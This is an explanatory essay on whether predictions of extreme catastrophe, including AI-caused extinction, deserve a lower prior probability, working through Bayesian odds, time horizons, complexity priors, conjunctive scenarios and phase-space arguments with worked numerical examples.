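# Are Claims of Extreme Catastrophe Less Probable A Priori? The Dispute over the Bigness Heuristic

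## The dispute and the probability theory it needs

The bigness heuristic is the rule that the larger a claim's implications, the more evidence one should want before accepting it. It matters most for predictions of catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity or, at the extreme, all of it. Some people hold that such a prediction starts out less probable because the event is so large. Others hold that size alone is not evidence either way. There is also an argument that catastrophe is the more likely outcome before considering any evidence.

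All of these positions turned up in one exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in about October 2025. Leo Gao, an AI researcher who posts there as leogao, wanted people to stop using an argument he kept seeing. The argument is roughly that critics call a 95% chance of doom from AI overconfident but see nothing overconfident in a 5% chance, which amounts to being 95% confident of the opposite. Gao thought this persuaded nobody who didn't already agree. He advised readers to base the amount of evidence they require on the "bigness of claim", because people without a safeguard like this risk being drawn into a false ideology.

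A respondent answered that the rule makes sense only for claims that may have been selected for what the respondent called memetic fitness. The essay *Information Hygiene* explains this as being catchy and shareable, independently of being true. Otherwise, the respondent said, a claim that something terrible will happen is not inherently less likely to be true than other claims.

A third commenter disagreed, arguing that small events happen more often than large ones and that people tend to have better evidence for their small claims than for their big ones. The commenter also thought that one should allow for the selection of claims from the outset, without first deciding to be suspicious.

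The respondent then used the argument about frequency to reach the opposite conclusion from the bigness heuristic. Most possible configurations of the universe support no life, so in one sense a claim of a very big and very bad event is far more likely on priors. On this argument, we should expect a lifeless outcome before seeing any evidence, and survival needs explaining. The respondent did not put much weight on this argument, though, and added that such coarse considerations give no strong starting belief about big claims or small ones.

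### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

It is hard to tell how much these people disagree, because "less likely" and "more evidence" can refer to several different quantities. Bayes' rule, which relates a probability before some evidence to the probability after it, distinguishes these quantities.

A prior probability is the probability one gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. The word is relative: what someone concluded yesterday, with all the evidence behind it, is their prior today. Odds express a probability as a ratio of true to false, so that odds of 1:1000 mean one chance that the claim is true for every thousand that it is false. That is a probability of 1/1001, or about 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With these three terms, Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

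posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Or, writing H for the claim, E for the evidence and P(E | H) for the probability of E given that H is true:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), and the same holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate.

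Suppose the odds are 1:1000 that a dam will fail within the next year, and an inspector then reports a crack. Suppose also that inspectors report such cracks in half of the dams that are about to fail and in 1% of those that are not. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the new odds are 50:1000, or 1:20, and the probability of failure is 1/21, about 4.8%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100,100 dams like this one, 100 will fail and 100,000 will hold. Inspectors report cracks in 50 of the dams that fail and 1,000 of the dams that hold, so 1 in 21 dams with a reported crack will fail.

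Given the report, failure is almost fifty times as probable as before, but the dam will still probably hold. So one person can be right that there is good evidence of danger while another is right that disaster is unlikely, and they may even be using the same numbers.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again if it is independent. If another inspector examines the dam without knowing of the first report, makes errors unrelated to the first inspector's and also finds the crack, the odds go from 1:20 to 50:20 and the probability to about 71%. If the new inspector copies the old report, the odds stay at 1:20. In the discussion of the forum post *Strong evidence is common*, Satvik Beri, who works in data science, said he thought a major cause of overconfidence is adding up many small pieces of information while neglecting the correlations between them. He also saw people become underconfident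 because they round strong evidence down to odds that look reasonable.

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratio needed is the desired odds divided by the starting odds. This gives a definite answer to the question in the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (2007). Going from odds of 1:1000 to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and going from even odds to 9:1, or 90%, takes another factor of nine.

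A bigger claim could need more evidence for two different reasons. Its prior might be lower. A claim that starts at odds of 1:1000 needs a hundred times as much evidence, measured by the likelihood ratio, as one that starts at 1:10. Or the prior might be the same and the standard higher. Someone who starts at 1:10 needs a likelihood ratio of 90 to become 90% sure and 990 to become 99% sure, and might reasonably insist on 99% before reorganising their life around the claim. Gao's wording, about the evidence one needs before being satisfied, fits either reading. Only a lower prior would make large claims less probable, and the respondent denied that they have one.

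The debating move that annoyed Gao also looks different in odds. A probability of 95% is 19:1 and a probability of 5% is 1:19, so the two are equally far from even odds. They are equally bold only for a person who starts from even odds, who needs a likelihood ratio of 19 in one direction or the other. A person who starts from 1:1000 needs a ratio of about 53 to reach 5% and a ratio of 19,000 to reach 95%. Such arguments therefore tend to move on to the choice of a reference class, the set of past cases whose frequencies are used to set the prior.

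### What "sceptical" runs together

A person who is sceptical of a predicted catastrophe may think that the event is improbable, that the prediction gives them little reason to change their mind, or that looking into it would be a waste of time. These attitudes often go together, but the size of the claim could be relevant to one and not the others.

An event and the assertion that it will happen each have their own causes and probability. Water pressure or bad concrete can cause the dam to fail. Someone might announce that it will fail because of a crack, but also because of a grudge against the builders or a wish for attention. A campaigner who has opposed the dam since its construction might predict its failure every January. He would make the prediction whether or not the dam was sound, so the likelihood ratio of his prediction is 1, and the odds stay at 1:1000.

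The campaigner's warning is not evidence that the dam is in danger or that it is safe. Showing that a speaker is unreliable removes the support his word gave to the claim, so the probability returns to what it was before he spoke. It would fall below that only if he were more likely to predict failure when the dam was sound than when it was not. People who have just caught someone making a bad argument for a conclusion often overlook this and treat the conclusion as less likely than it was before the argument.

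Most speakers fall between the inspector and the campaigner. The discussion of *Strong evidence is common* notes that evidence for a hypothesis that seems "fishy" can look just as good on the surface as evidence for an ordinary one, but is much more likely to turn up even if the hypothesis is false. In the dam example, suppose that people with something to gain circulate convincing reports of cracks, so that such reports appear for 25% of sound dams rather than 1%. The wording of the report is the same, but its likelihood ratio drops from 50 to 2, and the probability of failure given the report drops from 4.8% to about 0.2%.

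Sorted this way, the arguments on LessWrong overlap less than they seemed to. The frequency of small events and the lifelessness of most configurations are considerations about events, and if they are sound, they affect the prior. Memetic fitness and the suggestion that people have better evidence for their smaller claims concern assertions. Someone who accepted everything the respondent and the commenter wrote about assertions would know how much weight to give a prediction of human extinction, but would still have no idea how probable extinction is.

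Mixing the two can also lead a reader to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reader knows of many failed prophecies of doom. The reader may give a new prophecy a low likelihood ratio because prophecies evidently often appear when no doom is coming. If the reader also lowers the prior for the event solely because of those same failures, the reader counts them twice. A record of how often disasters actually occur would be a separate and better reason for a low prior.

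The remaining question is how much checking a claim deserves. *What is bunk?*, an essay on telling innovators from crackpots, argues that some claims, such as a person's report of being abducted by aliens, have such low priors that someone with limited resources can justifiably dismiss them without investigation. Later in the exchange, Gao defended his heuristic partly on similar grounds. He did not object to weighing the evidence for and against a proposition, but said that doing so takes a lot of effort and that people need some way to decide which propositions to weigh. He therefore thought the speaker should first show, with signals that are hard to fake, that the listener is not being tricked. The respondent thought instead that the bigger a claim is, the more it is worth the time needed to find out whether it is true.

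Gao and the respondent could both be right about this while agreeing on every probability. Whether to check a claim depends on how much time and effort the check takes, how likely it is to change what one does, and how bad it would be to get it wrong. A faint smell of gas in a kitchen usually has a harmless cause, but it would be foolish not to look at the stove. A forecast of light drizzle may be almost certainly correct, and few people would spend an hour verifying it.

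People can also err in the other direction, by treating a claim they declined to examine as one they examined and found false. Declining to examine a claim saves time but reveals nothing about whether it is true, so someone who began at odds of 1:1000 is still at 1:1000. After a few repetitions, though, the claim can easily come to feel refuted.

### Why a prediction needs a time horizon

The claim in the example was that the dam would fail within the next year. The example would have made little sense without that time limit, because a dam that nobody ever repairs or dismantles is almost certain to fail eventually.

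The period within which a predicted event is supposed to happen is its time horizon. What connects a probability over one horizon with a probability over another is the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, the probability that the event happens within T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T

because the dam has to get through every one of the T years in order to survive. With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the probability of failure is 0.1% over one year, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Over ten thousand years it is above 99.99%. An engineer who calls failure very unlikely and an engineer who calls it practically inevitable may have the same view of the concrete.

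An event that could happen in any year may still never happen, because its hazard rate can fall so fast that the total probability never gets near 1. Suppose the dam's hazard rate is 0.1% a year for the first century and halves with each century after that. The probability that it ever fails is then only about 18%. Two people may therefore agree about the next hundred years and still give very different probabilities that the dam will ever fail, because they disagree about how the risk changes after the first century.

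The time horizon also determines what one can learn by waiting. Suppose someone gives even odds that the dam will fail within ten years, with each year equally likely if it does. After five quiet years the probability should have dropped to a third, and after ten it is zero. Suppose the claim is instead that the dam will fail at some point, with a steady 0.1% chance each year. A quiet year is 99.9% probable even if that claim is true, so it is almost no evidence against it. If a prediction gives no date at all, no number of quiet years can refute it.

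In debates about AI, people often quote a "P(doom)", their probability that AI will bring about human extinction or something comparable, with no date attached. One person's 50% cannot be compared with another's 5% to see who is more worried if one means the next decade and the other means the whole future. Undated figures also cannot be used to test whether large events are less probable than small ones, since that comparison needs the same period for both. They can still convey that the speaker is worried, and one defence of quoting them is that the term is no vaguer than many others in ordinary use, and that 50% is alarming even if two people mean slightly different things by it.

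The LessWrong exchange had the same gap. The respondent's argument from lifeless configurations was about the claim that "in the future something very big and bad will happen", which gives no date. Even a firm believer in the bigness heuristic could accept that claim, because the Sun is slowly brightening and will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. They would dispute the claim that a catastrophe will happen this century.

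## What "big" and "bad" describe in the physical world

Even when a predicted event has a date, "big" can refer to how much physical change the event involves, how many people it affects, how unfamiliar it is, how much it matters for what anyone should do, or how bad it is. Most of the events people argue about are big in several of these senses, which makes it easy to reach a conclusion for a reason that applies to one sense and then extend it to another.

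The five come apart in less typical cases:

| Event | Physical change | People affected | Departure from the familiar | Importance for action | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supernova in an empty galaxy | Enormous | None | Small: astronomers find thousands a year | None | None |
| Single mutation that starts a pandemic | One molecule, at first | Up to billions | Mutations are routine, pandemics are not | High | High |
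| Bank collapse | Slight | Thousands to millions | Small | High for depositors and regulators | Moderate |
| Human extinction | Tiny beside the supernova | Everyone | No precedent | High if anyone can prevent it | On most views, the worst of the four |

A supernova's blast carries about as much energy as the Sun radiates over its ten-billion-year life. Human extinction is a minor physical event by comparison. All living people together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, and the planet would stay in the same orbit without them.

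The size of a viral mutation depends on whether one counts its consequences as part of the event. A copying error in one virus is about as small as a biological event can be, but the pandemic that follows may reach most of the world. Anyone who thinks the mutation is improbable because pandemics are huge would have to explain how the size of a pandemic could affect the chance of the copying error that caused it.

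Badness is different from the number of people affected. The invention of synthetic fertiliser affected billions of people and was good for most of them. Badness also doesn't depend on preventability, since an extinction would be equally bad whether or not anyone could prevent it.

In the next year, a supernova will almost certainly occur in some lifeless galaxy, and some bank will almost certainly fail. A new pandemic is much less likely, and extinction is less likely still. The largest physical event on the list is therefore one of the most likely. The column that fits this order best is departure from the familiar, as expected, since events become familiar largely by happening often. Four hand-picked events can't show how size and frequency are related in general, but they do show that the claim "big events are less probable" can't be checked until "big" is defined.

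### Can importance make an event improbable?

The respondent on LessWrong was unsure whether to focus on "big" or "bad", but thought the heuristic unproductive either way, because the physical universe is not made of either in the human sense. Spelled out, the argument is that the chances of what happens next depend on the present state of the world and the laws of physics, which relate quantities such as mass, charge and distance but have no term for importance. Two systems in the same physical state therefore have the same chances, even if people care far more about one of them. A lift cable with a given flaw and load is as likely to snap above six passengers as above sandbags of the same weight.

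Brian Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, makes a similar point about the word "observer", which he regards as a label our brains put on certain physical processes. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson: "The universe doesn't know or care whether we are intelligent or conscious". Tomasik and Hanson were discussing anthropics, the study of what people can infer from their own existence, but "catastrophe" is just as much a human label as "observer".

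The reply is that labels of this kind can still correlate with physical facts. People inspect passenger lifts more carefully than goods lifts because they care more about what is inside. Suppose that 1% of passenger cables and 10% of goods cables are frayed, and that 5% of frayed cables and 0.01% of sound ones snap each year. Then about 0.06% of passenger cables and about 0.5% of goods cables snap each year, so a passenger cable is about eight times less likely to snap.

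Both the argument and the reply are correct. Once an engineer has found that a cable is frayed, the chance that it will snap is 5% regardless of what hangs from it. Until then, whether it carries passengers is evidence about its condition. An event's importance doesn't directly change its probability, but it can be a useful clue for people who don't know the physical details, which includes nearly everyone who makes predictions.

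Tomasik gives much the same explanation of why forecasting from a reference class works. Someone in a first marriage can estimate how long it will last by looking at other people's marriages. Other people differ from that person, which introduces some bias, but the larger sample more than makes up for it. With unlimited data, the person would narrow the class to people almost identical to themselves. He calls the broad class "just a crutch", and no physical fact makes anyone a random member of it.

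The respondent had anticipated the point about maintenance and thought it extremely naive to take it at face value, since bad things happen to people all the time. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks maintenance guarantees safety, but it doesn't show that maintenance makes no difference, because a count of the bad things that happened leaves out the disasters that inspectors prevented.

A more serious problem for the reply is that the correlation can go in either direction. People also steal what others value, and armies aim missiles at cities because of who lives there. Maintenance depends on experience. Lifts are safe partly because engineers have studied lifts that fell, but they have no past human extinction to study. People look after what they value, which is a good reason to expect ordinary equipment to fail rarely, but a much weaker reason to expect no new kind of catastrophe.

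### Size is not complexity

Another reason some people call a large claim improbable is that it seems to violate Occam's razor, the advice not to multiply entities beyond necessity. The complexity penalty quantifies this advice as a prior probability that falls as the shortest full description of a hypothesis gets longer.

Yudkowsky's *Decoherence is Simple* (2008) uses a formal scheme called Solomonoff induction to explain why more complex hypotheses get lower prior probabilities. The scheme represents each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the hypothesis's predictions. A program L bits long gets a prior probability of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the prior. The prior must shrink with length because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs of that length, and the probabilities of all programs cannot sum to more than 1. An explanation can be short in English and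 still be complex in this sense. "The woman down the street is a witch; she did it" is eleven words, but a program that simulated a witch would be very long.

Evidence can overcome the penalty. A hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than its rival starts with odds of about a million to one against it, so it takes a likelihood ratio of about a million to make the odds even. If the hypothesis is that a coin always lands heads and the rival is that the coin is fair, each head doubles the odds, and twenty heads in a row are enough.

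The length of the program counts, not the amount of memory it uses when it runs. A program needs only a few more characters to draw a billion dots than to draw a thousand, and the equations that describe one galaxy also describe a hundred billion. Yudkowsky notes that people readily accept that a gram of hydrogen contains six hundred billion trillion atoms, and asks how much evidence they would need to accept a theory with that many separate laws.

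He makes an exception for cases where a prediction depends on exact details. If a theory works only when every particle starts in one particular place, its description must include those places, and each one counts against it. A commenter on his earlier essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible* objected that a program which predicts what we see must also specify where in the universe we are, and a larger universe has more places to choose from. On this view, a larger universe requires a modestly longer program. A universe with a billion times as many places needs at most about 30 more bits. Another commenter answered that the program needs only enough information about our location to predict the next observation. The leverage penalty, a prior that falls with the number of people a hypothesis says one person can affect, is based on a similar thought about being in a special position.

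Neither the rule nor its exceptions depend on how many people die. The same physics describes an asteroid ten metres wide and one ten kilometres wide, and the larger one need not take longer to describe, although its impact would do vastly more harm. Astronomers have good reason to expect fewer large impacts than small ones, but their evidence comes from counting asteroids and craters.

Some people doubt that simpler hypotheses are more probable. According to the notebook entry *Occam's Razor*, experience flatly contradicts that idea, but the razor is a valuable guide to inquiry because people who stick to the simplest theory that fits the evidence reach the truth faster. In the discussion of *Occam's Razor: In need of sharpening?*, a sceptic asks how Solomonoff induction would choose between Newton's force laws and the principle of least action, which give identical results. Writing the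 program for "a nuclear war this century" would be harder still. These doubts about the complexity penalty are reasonable, but they don't support the bigness heuristic, because giving up a prior against complicated claims doesn't create one against large claims.

### The nebulae that turned out to be galaxies

Yudkowsky also appeals to history in defending the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which there are vast numbers of worlds besides our own, against people who thought this was too many. According to *Decoherence is Simple*, people once used Occam's razor to argue against the suggestion that nebulae, the hazy patches seen through telescopes, were distant galaxies. He argues that the universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so a razor that penalised size would have a poor record.

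He had been less sure of the story in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, where he says that he "failed to Google a source" and that the objection may instead have been to the idea that the Milky Way consists of stars. The later essay presents the nebula version as fact, still without a source.

In the best-known argument about the nebulae, Heber Curtis of Lick Observatory and Harlow Shapley of Mount Wilson Observatory addressed the National Academy of Sciences in Washington in 1920. Curtis held that the spiral nebulae were separate galaxies, or "island universes", and Shapley disagreed. *The 1920 Shapley-Curtis Discussion* (Trimble, 1995) lists 14 points on which they differed, and the number of objects in the universe is not among them.

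Shapley relied mainly on measurements. His friend Adriaan van Maanen reported that he could see spirals rotating, which would have been impossible at such distances. Shapley also thought that the new stars that flared up in the spirals would have to be absurdly bright if the spirals were so far away. Both objections were reasonable, but van Maanen's rotations turned out not to exist, and the brightest of the new stars were supernovae, which astronomers had not yet recognised as a separate class. Edwin Hubble then settled the matter in Curtis's favour by finding Cepheids in some of the nebulae. Astronomers can work out a Cepheid's true brightness, and so its distance, from the period of its pulsation.

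Size did come into the dispute, though not in the way the anecdote suggests. Hoskin (1976), in *The 'Great Debate'*, reprints the main part of Shapley's address, in which Shapley claimed that the Milky Way was 300,000 light-years across, about ten times the older figure. He and Curtis agreed that if it was that large, the spirals could hardly be comparable systems. So Shapley rejected other galaxies partly because he believed ours was unusually big. The closest thing to a doubt about numbers is in a letter Hoskin quotes from Curtis's colleague R. G. Aitken, who greatly doubted "the visibility of half-a-million or more 'island universes'". But Aitken seems to have been asking what telescopes could show, and Shapley had not convinced him either.

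The 1920 dispute is poor evidence that a rule against big universes misled astronomers, though someone may have invoked Occam's razor against the galaxies on another occasion. The dispute also includes a bold claim about size that went too far, which was Shapley's. He put the Sun at least 60,000 light-years from the centre of the Milky Way, while Curtis put it about 10,000 away. The official figure when Trimble wrote was about 28,000.

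Yudkowsky's point about program length holds without the anecdote. Even if the universe had always turned out to be bigger than people thought, that would be evidence about how much exists, and we could infer little from it about how often large events happen.

### How much a claim specifies

A claim's probability also depends on how much it specifies, whatever its size. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a lottery has sold all of its million tickets. "Someone will win" involves a million people and is certain, while "my friend will win" involves one person and has a one-in-a-million chance.

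P(X and Y) can never exceed P(X), because X happens in every case where both happen. Adding ten yes-or-no details to a story divides it into 2^10, or 1,024, versions, whose probabilities add up to that of the original story. By contrast, "X or Y" is at least as probable as the likelier of the two.

"Some catastrophe will happen this century" is an "or" claim with many parts. If there were ten independent possible causes with a probability of 1% each, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 9.6%. A story about one of those causes, such as an engineered virus, might add six details about who releases it, where and how, each with an even chance of being right given the rest. The probability of that exact story is 1% divided by 64, or about 0.016%. Someone who finds the story far-fetched and someone who is worried about catastrophe may both be right. Even ruling out engineered viruses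 altogether would lower the probability of at least one catastrophe only from 9.6% to 8.6%.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than the general outcome it includes. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations, and that group gave the higher probability. In the forecasters' defence, the first group may not have thought of an invasion as a plausible route to a break, in which case its estimate was too low. A detailed scenario can legitimately make people more worried about the general outcome, but the scenario is still no more probable than that outcome.

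People disagree about which of these patterns applies to AI risk. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere notes that people who expect disaster tend to call it disjunctive, meaning that many different things could go wrong. Sempere leans towards the view that it is conjunctive, meaning that several steps must all happen. Estimates that multiply the probabilities of separate steps tend to come out lower. Critics take this as a sign that the method is biased, but Sempere thinks the alternative explanation, that the risk really does require all those steps, deserves some weight.

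The same risk can be both conjunctive and disjunctive. Suppose there are three independent routes to disaster, each with four steps, and each step has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Each route has a probability of about 6%, and the chance of at least one succeeding is about 18%. But if every route starts with the same 50% step, such as somebody building a sufficiently capable system, adding more routes can't raise the total above 50%. The total therefore depends partly on which steps the routes share, and we can't learn that from calling the risk conjunctive or disjunctive.

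Sempere also separates the probability of a great catastrophe caused by AI from the probability of human extinction given such a catastrophe. Logically, extinction cannot be more probable than catastrophe over the same period, because everyone's death is one way for a large share of humanity to die. In general, the probability that at least N people die can only stay level or fall as N rises. This rule doesn't determine how fast the probability falls. If nearly every catastrophe that could happen would also kill the survivors, extinction would be almost as probable as catastrophe. The rule also doesn't apply when neither event includes the other, so logic alone doesn't make extinction less probable than a catastrophe that kills between 20% and 30% of humanity.

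The LessWrong commenter who argued that small events happen more often than large ones added that "there are fewer kinds of smaller thing that happen". If both claims are right, large events are rarer and divided among more kinds, so a prediction of a particular kind of large event has, on average, a lower prior probability than a prediction of a particular kind of small one.

There are more possible large events than small ones if each event is described in full detail. If each person can fare in ten different ways, an event involving one person has ten versions and an event involving ten people has ten billion. But people who predict a pandemic don't specify how each person will fare. Their prediction covers all the versions together, so the number of versions is not a reason to doubt it. Similarly, the air molecules in a room can be arranged in a vast number of ways, and this is not a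 reason to distrust the thermometer.

The number of everyday kinds of event depends on who sorts them. Suppose a thousand small accidents and ten large ones happen in a year. If someone sorts the small ones into ten kinds and recognises a hundred possible kinds of large one, the average is 100 accidents per small kind and 0.1 per large kind. If they count falls from ladders and falls in the bath as separate kinds, and so on until there are 10,000 small kinds, the average per small kind is also 0.1. The sorting doesn't change the total number of small or large accidents. The commenter's other premise, that small events outnumber large ones, is about those totals, and one can check it against records of actual events.

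## Whether a mostly lifeless universe makes catastrophe likely

The respondent's argument from lifeless configurations uses no records of past events at all. Written out, it runs:

1. Most possible arrangements of matter contain no life.
2. We should treat the future state of the world as a random draw from the possible arrangements.
3. So the future will probably be lifeless.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is true in the sense physicists usually give "most", but the second is wrong for a world that starts out alive and changes gradually.

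### What "most arrangements" means

In classical physics, the exact state of a gas consists of the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of every particle. Position and momentum each take three numbers, so describing a system of N particles takes 6N numbers. Phase space is the set of all the system's possible states, with one point for each list of 6N numbers. As the particles move, the system's point traces a path through phase space, and the laws of motion determine that path.

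Phase space contains infinitely many points, so nobody can find out what most of them are like by counting. That requires a measure, which is a rule that gives each region a size. Physicists normally use volume because, according to Liouville's theorem, a region of states in an isolated system keeps the same volume as the system evolves, even if its shape changes. With most other measures, a set of states would become more or less probable just because time had passed.

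Entropy is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the volume of all the states that look the same on a large scale. If 100 molecules move freely in a box, the states with all of them in the left half take up 1/2^100 of the volume, or less than one part in 10^30. Gas that fills the whole box has higher entropy because far more states fill the box than leave half of it empty.

A living cell is a far more particular arrangement than a gas in half a box. Its atoms could be arranged in a vast number of other ways with the same total energy, nearly all of them lifeless. Quantum physics makes the total number of arrangements finite, and Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, cites a limit of about e^(3×10^122) for the observable universe. Nobody knows what fraction of these arrangements include a living thing, but the first premise requires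 only that the fraction be small, and there is little reason to doubt that.

Most places in the universe are lifeless, but that is different from most possible arrangements of the universe being lifeless. A universe with a single inhabited planet still counts as an arrangement that contains life.

Most lifeless arrangements of matter aren't the aftermath of a catastrophe, because almost none of them contain the Earth or even its ruins. If tomorrow's arrangement were drawn at random, we should expect to lose the Moon along with humanity. The argument also specifies no time period, so it applies as much to the next second as to the next billion years. Anyone who had used it daily since the beginning of history would have been wrong each time.

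### Why the future is not a random draw

The second premise relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give each possibility equal probability when one has no reason to favour any of them. But the resulting probabilities can depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

The standard example is a paradox that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then pick a random chord of the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than the triangle's sides? A forum post from May 2026, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, works through three answers:

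- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. If the first point is at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer than a side only when the second lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. The chord is longer when the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
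- Choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer when the midpoint is inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats the possibilities in some set as equally likely. The post concludes that "random" has no meaning until one knows something about how the choice is made.

The same problem arises with rates of catastrophe. Suppose we know only that an annual hazard rate is between one in a million and one in a hundred. If we spread our belief evenly over the rate itself, there is a 90% chance that it is above one in a thousand. If we spread our belief evenly over the logarithm of the rate, so that each factor of ten gets the same share, the chance is 25%.

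Lacki found that two priors meant to express ignorance about how likely intelligence is to evolve on a suitable planet can give extremely different results. One spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of that probability, with the lower limit set by the number of configurations of the universe. It gives a probability of roughly 10^−122 that there are aliens in the observable universe. He points out that hardly any evidence could then persuade anyone that they exist, because no one could rule out fraud or hallucination to that degree. His own prior spreads belief roughly evenly over the logarithm of the number of conditions that intelligence might require, so that ten to a hundred conditions get about as much weight as a hundred to a thousand. It gives 18%, or between 1.4% and 47% under other assumptions.

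A defender of the lifeless-configurations argument could reply that physics offers a natural measure, volume in phase space, so the paradox doesn't arise. That is a fair defence of the first premise, but not of the second, because we know something about the state the world is starting from.

There are about 8 × 10^67 ways to order a pack of 52 cards, and only one is the order in which a new pack leaves the factory. Even so, a new pack left in a drawer will still be in that order tomorrow. If someone swaps two randomly chosen cards every day, the pack will be thoroughly mixed in about four months. If they make one swap a century, it will take more than ten thousand years, even though the number of disordered arrangements is the same.

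The useful quantity for the Earth is therefore the probability that it will be lifeless in 2126, given its present state and the laws of motion. The fraction of phase space in which the planet is lifeless might be a sensible estimate for someone who knew neither.

### A model with two rates

A simple model shows what the share of lifeless states can and can't tell us. Suppose a planet is always either living or lifeless. A living planet has a hazard rate a of becoming lifeless each year, and a lifeless planet has a rate b of coming back to life. In a very large collection of such planets, let L be the lifeless share. Each year a(1 − L) of the planets die and bL revive. The share stops changing when these are equal, which gives

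L = a / (a + b)

For a planet that is alive now, the probability that it will be lifeless T years from now is

[a / (a + b)] × [1 − e^(−(a + b)T)]

The first factor is the long-run share. The second grows from 0 towards 1 and describes how quickly the planet gets there. Two examples show how little the first factor reveals about the second:

| | Slow planet | Fast planet |
|---|---|---|
| a, per year | 10^−6 | 10^−2 |
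| b, per year | 10^−12 | 10^−8 |
| Long-run lifeless share | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |
| Probability of being lifeless after 100 years | 0.01% | 63% |
| After 10,000 years | 1% | 99.9999% |
| After 1,000,000 years | 63% | 99.9999% |

The share depends only on the ratio of a to b, so multiplying both rates by ten thousand leaves it unchanged but raises the risk over a century, which depends almost entirely on a. The share can also change while the risk stays about the same. If b were 10^−6 on the slow planet, the planet would be lifeless only half the time in the long run, but its risk over the next century would still be about 0.01%.

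Volumes in phase space work in the same way. Once an isolated system has settled down, as much volume flows out of the living region each year as flows into it. So a times the living volume equals b times the lifeless volume, and the volumes fix the ratio of the rates but neither rate on its own. Similarly, carbon is more stable as graphite than as diamond under ordinary conditions, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

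The long-run share sets an upper limit on the probability that a planet that starts out alive will be lifeless at a given date. A limit of 10% would be reassuring, but a limit of 99.9999% rules out almost nothing, so the first premise is compatible with both a very safe century and a very dangerous one.

For human extinction, b is practically zero, since nobody expects humans to evolve again. The long-run share is then 1 for any constant hazard rate above zero, so it is the same in a safe world as in a dangerous one.

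### Whether living things keep the risk low

One might object that the model leaves out how living things protect themselves. Organisms heal, and societies have hospitals and fire brigades. These responses help keep them in the tiny region of phase space where life is possible, so perhaps *a* is very low.

This doesn't conflict with the tendency of entropy to increase, because the Earth isn't an isolated system. It absorbs energy from the Sun and gives off about the same amount as heat, in roughly twenty times as many photons, so the outgoing radiation has much more entropy than the incoming sunlight. Plants use this difference in entropy to build sugar, and animals live on the plants. A fridge likewise uses electricity to stay cold while warming the kitchen.

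*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that organisms evolved to cope with dangers that no amount of intelligence could have predicted. That may be so, but most species that ever lived have died out, so for them this ability only delayed extinction.

The objection about maintenance concerns whether disasters spread, because repair keeps them from spreading even when it fails to prevent them. The respondent's reply, that bad things happen to people all the time, concerns only how often disasters happen. Suppose that d serious disasters happen somewhere in the world each year, and that each has a probability q of growing until it kills everyone. The hazard rate a is then about d × q. With a thousand disasters a year, a is 10^−6, the slow planet's rate, if q is one in a billion, and 10^−2, the fast planet's rate, if q is one in a hundred thousand. Humanity's long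 survival is some evidence that q is low for familiar disasters.

Repair also tends to come from outside the damaged area. After an earthquake, rescuers arrive from other cities, and the skin around a cut supplies the cells that close it. A disaster that affects the whole world at once leaves no unaffected area to send help. It may also disable the repairers, as an epidemic does when it kills doctors and nurses. So repair offers less protection against an event that starts out worldwide.

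### When a new process searches widely

Past hazard rates are a good guide only while the processes behind them stay the same. If someone takes the pack of cards out of the drawer and shuffles it thoroughly, the years it spent in order no longer matter, and "a random draw from all possible orders" describes it very well. The second premise would be just as reasonable if some new process quickly moved matter into states far from the present one, regardless of whether those states supported life.

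Real searches rarely treat all outcomes alike, because they keep some results and discard others. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments of this type to the creationist argument that nature could never have found a working protein by chance because very few of the possible sequences work. Natural selection keeps what works and varies it, so it doesn't have to find a working protein in a single draw. Working proteins are common in nature even though they are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

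A selective search can still turn up something dangerous. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues were looking for a refrigerant that would neither burn nor poison people, and they settled on chlorofluorocarbons. They had no test for effects on the ozone layer. The stability they had selected for made these compounds safe in a kitchen, but it also allowed them to reach the stratosphere intact, where they destroyed ozone. Most chemicals wouldn't have done this, so anyone who judged the risk by counting chemicals would have thought it was small.

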